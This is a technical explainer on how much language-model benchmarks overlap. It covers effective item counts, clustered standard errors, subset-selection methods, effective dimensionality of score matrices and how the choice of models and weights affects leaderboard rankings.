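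But scores on two separate halves can agree closely even if no items are repeated, because almost any sample can rank models of widely different ability. The table gives the expected Pearson correlation between subset and full scores for an imaginary benchmark of 1,000 equally difficult items. It assumes that the models average 50% and that each model's results on different items are independent.

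| Spread of the models' true accuracy (standard deviation) | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 3 points | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 5 points | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 15 points | 0.96 | over 0.99 |

With a spread of five points, half the items pass the 0.95 threshold, so this benchmark would count as half redundant even though none of its items overlap. With a spread of 15 points, it would count as 90% redundant.

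The spread of scores might also explain why the top 50 models needed more items. If the best models have closer scores, they would need more items on any test, so the result may not mean that benchmarks are less redundant for stronger models, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude. RealWorldQA might need nearly 80% of its items because the models' scores are close, its items are noisy or the test is short, rather than because its questions are unusually varied. Percentages are also hard to compare across benchmarks of different sizes, since half of a 10,000-item test is 5,000 items.

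Designers of exams for people call agreement between halves of a test "reliability", and they want it high. The subsampling test is useful to someone who pays for model runs, because it shows how few questions are needed to rank a particular set of models.

### The effective number of items

A direct measure of overlap has to remove the effect of ability first. Strong models pass more items than weak ones, so results on different items correlate even when the items don't overlap. Item response theory estimates each model's chance of passing each item, and the residual is the actual result minus that chance. If a model has a 70% chance, its residual is 0.3 when it passes and −0.7 when it fails. Two items that need the same obscure theorem tend to have residuals with the same sign, because a model that knows the theorem does better than expected on both.

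Let *r* be the average correlation between the residuals of two items, over all pairs. If each item's residual has variance *v*, the variance of the average of *n* items is

(*v*/*n*) · (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Independent items would have a variance of *v*/*n*. The effective number of items is therefore

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Survey statisticians call the divisor the design effect. It also applies to surveys that interview people in groups, such as households, whose members give similar answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives this version of the formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish.

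The formula measures how much copied questions reduce precision. The benchmark in the earlier example, where copies reversed a ranking, had 80 distinct questions and 20 copies of another question. Pairs of copies make up 190 of the 4,950 pairs of items. If copies always get the same result and all other pairs are independent, *r* is 190/4,950, or 0.038, and the effective number is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.038), or about 21. The benchmark has 81 different questions but is only as precise as 21 independent ones, because a fifth of the score depends on a single result. Merging the copies into one question would raise the effective number to 81.

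In real benchmarks, any two items usually overlap much less, but there are so many pairs that the combined effect can still be large. An informal analysis in 2026 estimated *r* at about 0.0008 for Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, using the results of about 70 models on about 1,000 items. With that *r*, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.0008, or about 1.8, so 1,000 items are worth about 556 independent items.

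| Items | Effective number if *r* = 0.0008 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 556 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 |
| no limit | 1,250 |

The effective number of items has a ceiling of 1/*r* only if new items are as closely related to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. If every item instead had one exact twin and were independent of all the others, *r* would be 1/(*n* − 1), which falls as the test grows. The effective number would then always be half the actual number, with no ceiling. Developers might therefore get past 1,250 by adding new kinds of problems, but probably not by adding more of the same kinds.

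The estimate of *r* also depends on the method. Averaging the residual correlations and correcting for a known bias gave 0.0019. Giving more weight to items with more Fisher information lowered this to 0.0013. The figure of 0.0008 came from measuring the design effect at different test sizes and fitting a straight line. By these three estimates, 1,000 items are worth 345, 435 or 556 independent items. A first attempt put the ceiling at 26 because it used the number of models in the bias correction instead of the number of items.

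Developers would most like to know *r* before they pay experts to write hundreds more questions, but the estimate is least reliable at that stage. With 200 Omni-MATH items, the estimate was 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 0.0010. The range within one standard deviation is 0.0005 to 0.0025, so 1,000 items could be worth anywhere from 286 to 667. With 800 items, the standard deviation fell to 0.00025. Results from more models would also make the estimate more reliable.

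The formula also assumes that all items are equally informative and that correlations across many models describe the uncertainty about one model. Neither assumption is quite true, so the figure of 556 is best taken as a sign that the overlap is substantial, not as an exact count.

### Questions that share a passage or image

Often a developer already knows which items overlap, because several questions are about the same passage or picture. In that case the loss of precision can be calculated from a single model's results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

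SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) · Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (*s*_{i,c} − *s̄*)(*s*_{j,c} − *s̄*)]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *s*_{i,c} is the score on question *i* in group *c*, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every pair of questions in the same group. If a model tends to do well on all the questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, most of the products are positive and the standard error rises.

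Suppose a model answers 20 questions, two about each of ten passages. It gets both questions right for five passages and both wrong for the other five. The ordinary standard error, which treats the questions as independent, is √(0.25/20), or 11 percentage points. A clustered standard error also takes how far each answer's score is from the average and multiplies these deviations together for questions about the same passage. Here, these products add another 0.0125 to the variance and raise the standard error to 16 points, exactly what ten independent questions would give. If results within a passage were unrelated, the products would tend to cancel out and the standard error would stay near 11 points.

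Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in several languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
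|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures these models' average scores less precisely. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H, and a model's results on questions about the same passage are also more alike. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals in the Llama 3 report were probably too narrow for reading tests.

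Resampling can make the same adjustment. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, repeatedly draws whole groups of questions at random and measures how much the average varies. Repeated answers to one question can also be treated as a group. If a model answers 100 questions five times each, the standard error should come from the 100 question averages, not the 500 individual answers.

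Neither method can detect overlap between groups, such as two passages on the same topic. Both also need enough groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum because standard errors tend to be too small with fewer.

The usual confidence intervals also understate uncertainty on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions where they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When the questions came in groups, even the clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, its computed standard error is zero, even though its true accuracy is still uncertain. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals, which can include an estimate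 of how much the groups differ. For ungrouped questions, the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, also works well.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one, because a hard passage lowers both scores. If two models answer the same questions, Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference is

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · corr)

where corr is the correlation between the two models' results. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the models had answered separate sets of questions. A test can therefore be good at ordering models even if its estimate of each model's accuracy is rough.

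### Choosing a small subset

A test can also be shortened by choosing items deliberately instead of at random. If many older models have already been tested on the full benchmark, their results can show which items to keep and how to predict the full score from those items.

tinyBenchmarks and metabench are two early examples. As Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao describe it, tinyBenchmarks fits an item response model to the older results and sorts the items into clusters with similar fitted properties. It keeps one typical item from each cluster and gives it a weight based on the cluster's size. Its most accurate version then combines the weighted score with predicted results on the items it left out. metabench covers six datasets at once. According to *100 instances is all you need* (2024), it takes a random sample from each dataset and then keeps the items that give the most Fisher information.

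Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao instead start with the item whose results share the most mutual information with the total score. They then repeatedly add the item with the highest ratio of information shared with the total to information shared with the items already chosen. A regression predicts the full score from results on the chosen items and on pairs of them. With 30 older models and a tenth of each benchmark's items, the root-mean-square error was 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the plain average of a random tenth. The regression was needed only for predicting scores, since a plain average of the chosen items ranked the models just as well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82 for both.

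Other methods use much smaller subsets. *MetaEval*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, groups items by discrimination and related properties and keeps one from each group. At best, 2.5% of MMLU-Pro, about 300 items, gave an average error of 1.2%. A random sample of 300 would be off by about two points on average, so the method does improve on random sampling, but by less than the 2.5% figure suggests. The study used 213 models from a public leaderboard, 80% to fit the method and the rest to test it.

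A new benchmark may have results from only a handful of models. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore choose items using the internal states of ten source models, which contain more detail than right-or-wrong marks. The models being tested then need to answer only the chosen items.

| Benchmark | Items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items | Average error, chosen items | Average error, random items |
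|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20 | 0.872 | 0.815 | 4.7 points | 6.0 points |
| GSM8K | 50 | 0.938 | 0.917 | 3.2 points | 3.7 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 20 | 0.824 | 0.793 | 6.9 points | 8.7 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50 | 0.913 | 0.905 | 4.5 points | 5.4 points |

The chosen items were better in every row, but most of their advantage in ranking had disappeared by 50 items. An average error of three to five points is also larger than the gap between many competing models.

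### Separating models with similar scores

A high rank correlation can hide errors between models of similar strength, where they matter most, because it also counts many easy comparisons between strong and weak models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) instead measures how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. The paper tests several methods of selecting the subset on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, with results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 on the others.

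To order two models reliably with ten items, the best method needed them to be at least 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (the paper's abstract gives 4) and 6.5 on GPQA. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20. With about 250 items (200 for GPQA), every method needed a gap of two points or less, and random sampling did about as well as the others.

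Smaller gaps are common among models of similar size. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least five points, but 51% of the pairs were no more than five points apart. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of two points, and 21% of the pairs were no more than two points apart.

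The 80% standard is lenient too, since a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. Suppose two models differ by two points and only one of them is right on 20% of the items. A random sample of about 350 items will put them in the right order 80% of the time, but a two-point lead is statistically significant at the 5% level only with about 1,900 items. A few hundred items may be enough for choosing which training run to continue, where a mistake does little harm, but they are weak support for a public claim that one model is better.

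### Predicting better new models

The most serious weakness of these methods is in predicting the scores of a new model that is better than all the older ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each. In one test, they split the models at random, so the new models resembled the old ones. In the other, they fitted the methods to the worst half of the models and predicted the scores of the best 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

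| Method | Similar models: 50 items | 100 items | 200 items | Better models: 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks (combined version) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Corrected average | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

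For similar models, a regression on 50 random items predicted the full score better than tinyBenchmarks did with its carefully chosen items. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how results on a few items relate to the full score, rather than from choosing the items.

That relationship did not hold for better models. The regression was fitted to weak models and could not extend the pattern to scores above their range. Adding items barely reduced the error, because it came from the old models rather than from the sample. tinyBenchmarks did much better, but still slightly worse than a plain average.

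The last method in the table, which statisticians call augmented inverse propensity weighting, also uses older results but corrects for bad predictions. It predicts the new model's result on every item, then compares the predictions for the sampled items with those for the rest:

estimate = sample average + (1 − *n*/*N*) · (average prediction for unsampled items − average prediction for sampled items)

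Here *n* is the number of items in the sample and *N* is the number in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model gets 60% of a 50-item sample right. If the predictions average 55% on the sampled items and 58% on the others, the sample was probably a little too hard. The estimate then rises by 0.95 (the share of items not sampled) × 3 points, to about 62.9%. If the predictions are all too low by the same amount, the error cancels out in the subtraction. This method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for better models, but with 200 items its average advantage had almost disappeared.

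Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also say that a plain random sample with twice as many items beats every other method. Their average errors support this for better models, where the error was 3.1 with 100 random items and 4.0 for the best method with 50. But for similar models, the regression with 50 items had a lower error (2.9) than the plain average with 100 (3.3).

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found the same breakdown in their own method. When they fitted it to the worst half of the models and tested it on the best 30%, its typical error rose from 1.9 to 11.4 points, while that of a plain random average rose only from 3.5 to 3.8. Its rankings also got worse, with Kendall's τ falling from 0.84 to 0.51. An unfamiliar developer was much less of a problem, since the error stayed at 1.9 when they held out a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama.

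Developers who use a chosen subset to test a new model can check its estimate by also running a random sample of a few hundred other items. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, the old results probably don't predict the new model's performance well, and the random sample gives the safer estimate until someone runs the full test.

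## Overlap between benchmarks and the number of independent signals

Two benchmarks can have no questions in common and still rank models in the same order. Reporting both then provides little more evidence than reporting one, and averaging the two scores counts the same strength twice. Researchers measure this overlap from a score matrix, which has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The same methods work for the categories within one benchmark, with a column for each category.

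### Average correlation with the other categories

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues rank the models separately on each category of a benchmark. A category's redundancy is the average correlation between its ranking and the rankings from all the other categories:

*ρ*(*Xᵢ*) = (1/(*m* − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} corr(*Rᵢ*, *Rⱼ*)

Here *m* is the number of categories and *Rᵢ* is the ranking from category *i*. Averaging over all categories gives a single value for the whole benchmark. The same formula, applied to benchmarks instead of categories, measures how much one benchmark overlaps with others in its field.

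They applied the formula to MMBench, a test of image understanding, separately for the 50 best and 50 worst models. Among the bottom 50, most pairs of categories correlated above 0.6. The overlap was noticeably lower among the top 50, although some pairs, such as image emotion and social relations, still overlapped strongly. Celebrity recognition overlapped least with the other categories, presumably because it depends on knowing particular faces, while the others mostly test perception.

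Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by saying that weak models lack basic abilities, so improving these raises their scores in every category. A wider spread of ability among the bottom 50 could also raise the correlations, as it could in the subsampling test. The researchers recommend leaving out models that do badly at everything. This makes the result more relevant to someone choosing among good models, but the measured overlap then depends on which models the analyst excludes.

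A category's average correlation with the others can also hide a duplicate. If one of 11 categories exactly duplicates another and is uncorrelated with the other nine, its average correlation is only 0.1, so it looks almost independent.

### Labels are a poor guide to overlap

Benchmarks with the same label may rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It sorted 17 capability benchmarks into four concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks into seven, such as bias and refusal. If the labels were accurate, benchmarks that share a label should correlate more strongly than those that don't.

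For capabilities, benchmarks with different labels often correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. For safety, even benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, mattered more than a shared concept. The accuracy score of BBQ, which is supposed to measure bias, correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ often provides the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a good bias result in those releases may partly reflect better reasoning.

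Two bias benchmarks may correlate weakly because they define bias in different but reasonable ways, so a weak correlation does not prove that either is bad.

In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) counted how many pairs of datasets in three large collections are related. For each pair, they fitted straight lines, exponential curves and power laws in both directions and kept the best fit. They called a pair unrelated if its best R² was below 0.5.

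| Collection | Models | Pairs of datasets | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 29 | 120 | 37.5% |
| MMLU | 79 | 1,653 | 7.7% |
| BigBenchLite | 45 | 2,701 | 61.6% |

MMLU's subjects overlap far more than BigBenchLite's tasks, and 92.3% of MMLU subject pairs count as related. But the test for a relationship is lenient, because an R² of 0.5 leaves half the variance unexplained and keeping the best of six fits favours high values. Many of the related pairs may therefore be far from interchangeable.

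Another problem with public score tables is that few models may have scores on both benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research. They attribute such high correlations between benchmarks in different categories to which models were in the sample.

### Effective dimensionality

Pairwise correlations become hard to read as the number of benchmarks grows. Sha and Zhao summarize the whole correlation matrix with its effective dimensionality, which counts the independent directions in which models differ, weighting each direction by how much the models vary along it.

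1. Subtract each benchmark's average score from its column, so that only differences between models remain.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits the differences into unrelated directions. The square of each singular value, *σ*², is the amount of variation in that direction.
3. Divide the square of the sum of these amounts by the sum of their squares:

effective dimensionality = (Σ *σᵢ*²)² / Σ *σᵢ*⁴

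If all the variation is in one direction, the result is 1. If it is split equally between *k* directions, the result is *k*.

Suppose benchmarks A, B and C have equally spread scores. A and B correlate at 0.96, and C is unrelated to both. The squared singular values are then proportional to 1.96 (what A and B share), 1 (C) and 0.04 (the difference between A and B). The effective dimensionality is

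(1.96 + 1 + 0.04)² / (1.96² + 1² + 0.04²) = 9 / 4.84 = 1.86

The three benchmarks therefore count as slightly fewer than two. A and C alone would count as exactly two, so adding B lowers the figure even though it removes no information. The measure depends on how evenly the variation is divided, and adding B makes the variation along the direction it shares with A almost twice as large as the variation along C's. Effective dimensionality is useful for detecting this kind of imbalance, but it doesn't measure the total amount of information.

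When all the benchmarks have the same spread, the calculation needs only their correlations. The result is *k*² divided by the sum of the squared correlations, counting each pair twice and including each benchmark's correlation of 1 with itself. If every pair has the same correlation *r*, this simplifies to

effective dimensionality = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²)

This resembles the formula for the effective number of items, but with *r* squared, so a correlation of −0.96 lowers the count as much as one of +0.96.

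### Six scores with fewer than two signals

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard averaged six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR and MMLU-Pro. In March 2026, Sha and Zhao reported an effective dimensionality of 1.66 for its 4,576 models. The figure ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subgroups divided by model family, size and openness.

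BBH and MMLU-Pro overlapped most, with a correlation of 0.96 across all models and at least 0.88 in every subgroup. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which correlated most weakly with the other benchmarks, changed it by 0.30.

Sha and Zhao divide the effective dimensionality, 1.7, by the number of benchmarks, six, to get an "information density" of 0.28, and conclude that only 28% of the reported scores carry independent information. This conclusion is too strong. Six benchmarks that all correlated with one another at 0.7 would also have an effective dimensionality of 1.7, but the scores on any five would leave about 36% of the variance in the sixth unexplained. Some of that variance would be noise, but some could reflect real differences between models.

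The choice of benchmarks and weights had a large effect on which model ranked first. Without MMLU-Pro, the ranking stayed similar overall (Kendall's τ of 0.946), but the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of draws, and 23 models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of draws. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

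The leader changes with the weights because the benchmarks disagree about which models are best, and those models' averages are presumably close together. Sha and Zhao present the changes as a consequence of redundancy, but overlap alone can't cause them. If all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, changing the weights wouldn't change the leader. Overlap does affect how much weight each side of the disagreement gets. For example, including both BBH and MMLU-Pro in the average favors models that are good at what both benchmarks measure.

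In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) found even less agreement about first place in a 12-benchmark suite that combined both versions of the leaderboard. Wang split the benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times. The two sets had different leaders in 92% of the splits, and on average 2.83 of the top five models changed.

### Many categories, few signals

A benchmark can have many more categories than independent signals. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests how well models use software tools, in 20 categories. Sha and Zhao grouped these categories by how similarly they ranked 109 models and got seven groups. One group contained simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, with correlations of up to 0.84. Across 1,000 individual questions, the effective dimensionality was only 1.5, and a single direction accounted for 81% of the variation. The 14 subjects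 of MMLU-Pro overlap even more, with an average correlation of 0.95 and an effective dimensionality of 1.1.

BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical coding tasks, had by far the most varied results of the 22 benchmarks and suites in the study, with an effective dimensionality of 29 based on 153 models. Sha and Zhao then tested how many of the directions of variation were real. They shuffled the results 100 times to see how large a direction could arise by chance, and only eight were larger. They also split the models into random halves and compared the directions found in each. The correlation between halves was 0.86 for the largest direction, 0.69 for the next, and below 0.5 from the third onwards. They conclude that two or three directions are reliably reproducible.

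Sampling tasks from more libraries, and so from more topics, added almost no variety. A sample of 100 tasks that all used pandas, a library for data analysis, had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with about 19 for a sample of 100 tasks from seven libraries.

The cause of the variety is less clear. The overlap in libraries, the difference in difficulty and the length of the solutions together explained only 10.6% of the variation in how strongly pairs of tasks correlated. Sha and Zhao attribute the remaining variation to the logic of the tasks, such as different algorithms and control flow, but they did not measure this, and some of that variation must be noise. They also picked the 100 tasks with the most similar results, which lowered the count to about 10, but selecting tasks this way is bound to lower the count, so the result doesn't identify a cause either.

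There is also no good evidence on whether the number of categories generally predicts variety. Across 12 benchmarks, the correlation between the two was −0.04, but it was +0.96 without BigCodeBench.

### Why pass-or-fail results inflate the count

Correlations between individual questions are usually low, even when all the questions measure the same ability. Suppose 90% of models pass an easy question, 10% pass a hard one, and every model that passes the hard one also passes the easy one. The two questions never rank a pair of models in opposite orders, but the correlation between their pass/fail results is only 0.11. Lucky guesses and careless mistakes lower it further.

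These low correlations make a test look more varied than it is. If 100 questions all measure one ability but correlate at only 0.2, the effective dimensionality is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.04), or about 20. When Sha and Zhao simulated pass-or-fail tests with 1 to 20 true abilities, the effective dimensionality was 1.5 to 8 times too high. It still put the tests in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.98. A tetrachoric correction, which estimates how strongly two results would correlate if they weren't reduced to pass or fail, roughly halves the effective dimensionality of real benchmarks.

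Effective dimensionality also depends on the size of the matrix, because it can't exceed the number of models or the number of columns, whichever is smaller. GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, had 3,098 entries but only three scores (one for each difficulty level), so its effective dimensionality was 1.2 out of a maximum of 3. Using ten models instead of 153 lowered BigCodeBench's effective dimensionality from 29 to 7. For MMLU-Pro, scores on individual questions gave an effective dimensionality of 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 with a different set of 118, while subject scores gave 1.1, so none of these figures can be treated as the number of independent signals in the benchmark.

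One remedy is to compare the result with what random data would give. For *T* columns and *N* models, the approximate effective dimensionality of unrelated scores is

*T* · *N* / (*T* + *N*)

For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 software repair tasks and 134 AI agents, this is 105.7, while the observed value is 7.9. Another remedy is to compare benchmarks at the same matrix size. With 300 questions and 50 models each, BigCodeBench had 19.7, SWE-bench Verified 7.5 and BFCL 1.5. The benchmarks were in the same order as before, so their order is more trustworthy than the raw counts.

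Effective dimensionality can be lower than the number of signals in a benchmark, although Sha and Zhao call it an upper bound. Parallel analysis counts the directions that are larger than random data would produce, and for BFCL it gives three, twice the effective dimensionality. Effective dimensionality weights directions by size, so a small direction adds little to it even when it is real.

### Counting the same robot skill twice

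*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, August 2026) examined 12 benchmarks for skills that robots need, such as judging distances and pointing at objects. It used scores for 51 models, taken from published reports and 159 new runs. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.487, lower than on many general leaderboards, but two pairs were close to interchangeable. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench correlated at 0.876, and Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which both test pointing, correlated at 0.860.

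To see whether this affected rankings, they replaced each pair with the average of its two scores and ranked the models again on the resulting ten columns. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by three or more places. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight, because models that were good at pointing had benefited from being tested on it twice. GPT-4o rose nine places and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight.

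The effect was probably larger because the pointing scores also varied most. Their standard deviations were 18 and 20 points, compared with 8 and 6 for EmbSpatial and CV-Bench. In an unweighted average of percentages, a benchmark with widely spread scores affects the ranking more than one where all models score about the same. Rescaling each benchmark's scores to the same spread before averaging would fix this, but merging duplicates doesn't.

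Navasardyan and Davtyan don't claim that the new ranking is the correct one, since merging is also a choice about weights. Pointing may deserve extra weight if a robot will mostly pick up objects, but that should be a deliberate choice rather than a result of how many pointing benchmarks exist.

They also predicted each benchmark's scores from the other 11 and tested the predictions on models left out of the fit. The R² ranged from 0.319 for RealWorldQA to 0.727 for Where2Place. A low value could mean that a benchmark tests something distinct or that its scores are noisy, and one set of scores isn't enough to tell which. The two close pairs have more in common than general ability. After the researchers removed the part of each score that nine general benchmarks could explain, these pairs still correlated at 0.78 and 0.80, while the average for all pairs fell to 0.25.

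### Agent benchmarks and the software around the model

When a model works as an agent, its score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two harnesses: Terminus-2, which works with every model, and the model developer's own (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). Each of the 16 configurations ran three times on every benchmark.

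With only the Terminus-2 results, one direction accounted for 73.7% of the variation. With all 16 configurations, the first direction accounted for 67.1% and a second for 10.1%. The second direction completely separated the Terminus-2 runs from the runs in developers' own harnesses. A suite of agent benchmarks can therefore appear to measure a second ability of the model when it is measuring the harness. The choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness.

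Shi and colleagues also looked for benchmarks that add something new, starting with the one that correlated least with the others and repeatedly adding whichever overlapped least with those already chosen. Once they had chosen 12, each of the other 42 had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12.

The 12 are not necessarily the most informative, because the procedure selects for low correlations, and noisy scores have low correlations too. Its first choice, CodePDE, has only five tasks, and another early choice, SLDBench, has eight. With 16 configurations of only eight models, some benchmarks will also look independent by chance.

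The largest direction accounted for only 32% of the variation across individual tasks, compared with 67.1% across benchmark scores. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that averaging tasks into benchmark scores hides real differences between models. It probably does, but averaging also removes noise, and we can't tell from the two percentages alone how much of each was lost.

### One signal or several on frontier models

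Benchmark scores for recent general-purpose models overlap even more than those on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. In it, 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and one model could appear several times with different reasoning settings. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and one direction accounted for 79.4% of the variation, which implies an effective dimensionality of about 1.5. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) had already found a similar overlap in Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks, where one factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

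Parallel analysis also kept only one factor in Zhu's data. By that rule, the four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work, including GDPval, measured nothing separate from the academic ones.

A prediction test gave a different result. Zhu left out one of the four work benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. Using three factors instead of one improved the predictions slightly, lowering the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. Three factors also predicted the academic benchmarks better, so the extra information was not specific to professional work. The advantage held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

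The prediction test shows that directions too small to pass a counting rule can still contain useful information. Using any number of directions from two to five gave better predictions than using one, so the test doesn't show that there are exactly three.

### How the choice of models changes the overlap

Wang calculated the effective dimensionality of several benchmark suites, first using all models and then using only the better-performing half. The last column of the table gives the values from Sha and Zhao's formula for unrelated scores.

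| Suite | Models | Effective dimensionality | Expected from unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 benchmarks | 458 | 1.88 | 5.9 |
| Better half | 229 | 2.86 | 5.8 |
| Both leaderboard versions, 12 benchmarks | 295 | 2.11 | 11.5 |
| Better half | 148 | 4.80 | 11.1 |
| LiveBench, 7 scores | 37 | 2.63 | 5.9 |
| Better half | 19 | 4.74 | 5.1 |

In every suite, the count rises when only the better half of the models is included. Wang suggests that differences in general ability dominate the full population and hide smaller differences in particular strengths. But noise also raises the count, and it makes up a larger share of the differences between models that are closer in overall ability. For the 19 better models on LiveBench, the count is almost what unrelated scores would give, so it is weak evidence of four or five separate abilities.

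More varied benchmarks also raise the number of independent signals. The scores of 49 models on 31 benchmarks, ranging from coding to writing, had an effective dimensionality of 7.12.

Measured overlap, however, rises and then falls as models improve. Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 leaderboard models by average score and examined 500 at a time. The effective dimensionality was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 for fairly strong models, and rose again to 2.52 for the strongest. The low point may not mean that the benchmarks agreed. When models have nearly equal averages, a higher score on one benchmark must come with lower scores on others, and a strong trade-off of this kind also lowers the effective dimensionality.

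Choosing which models to include can even reverse the correlation between two tests. Suppose six models score (10, 10), (20, 20), (30, 30), (40, 60), (50, 50) and (60, 40). The correlation across all six is +0.77 because general ability raises both scores, but among the three strongest it is −1 because they differ only in which test suits them better.

Something similar may explain the reversal between MATH and MuSR mentioned earlier, from a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models to −0.64 in a group of 188. The smaller group contained the models with public scores for each subtask, and well-known models were overrepresented in it. Six of the 15 pairs of benchmarks were clearly negatively correlated in this group, although all 15 were positively correlated in the full population. For MATH and MuSR, the correlation was −0.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and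 −0.30 among the 50 larger ones. Someone choosing between models of similar size might therefore face a trade-off that the full leaderboard doesn't show.

### How well one average can represent two benchmarks

A negative correlation limits how much a combined score can tell a reader about either benchmark. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks correlate at *ρ*, no weighted average with positive weights can correlate with *both* of them at more than

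√((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

Equal weights reach this limit. If both scores have a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2 + 2*ρ* and a covariance of 1 + *ρ* with each score. Dividing this covariance by the square root of the sum's variance gives the formula. Giving one benchmark more weight raises the average's correlation with that benchmark but lowers its correlation with the other.

| Correlation between the two benchmarks | Example | Highest correlation of an average with both | Effective dimensionality of the pair |
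|---|---|---|---|
| +0.96 | BBH and MMLU-Pro | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| +0.5 | MATH and MuSR, 4,576 models | 0.87 | 1.60 |
| 0 | two unrelated benchmarks | 0.71 | 2.00 |
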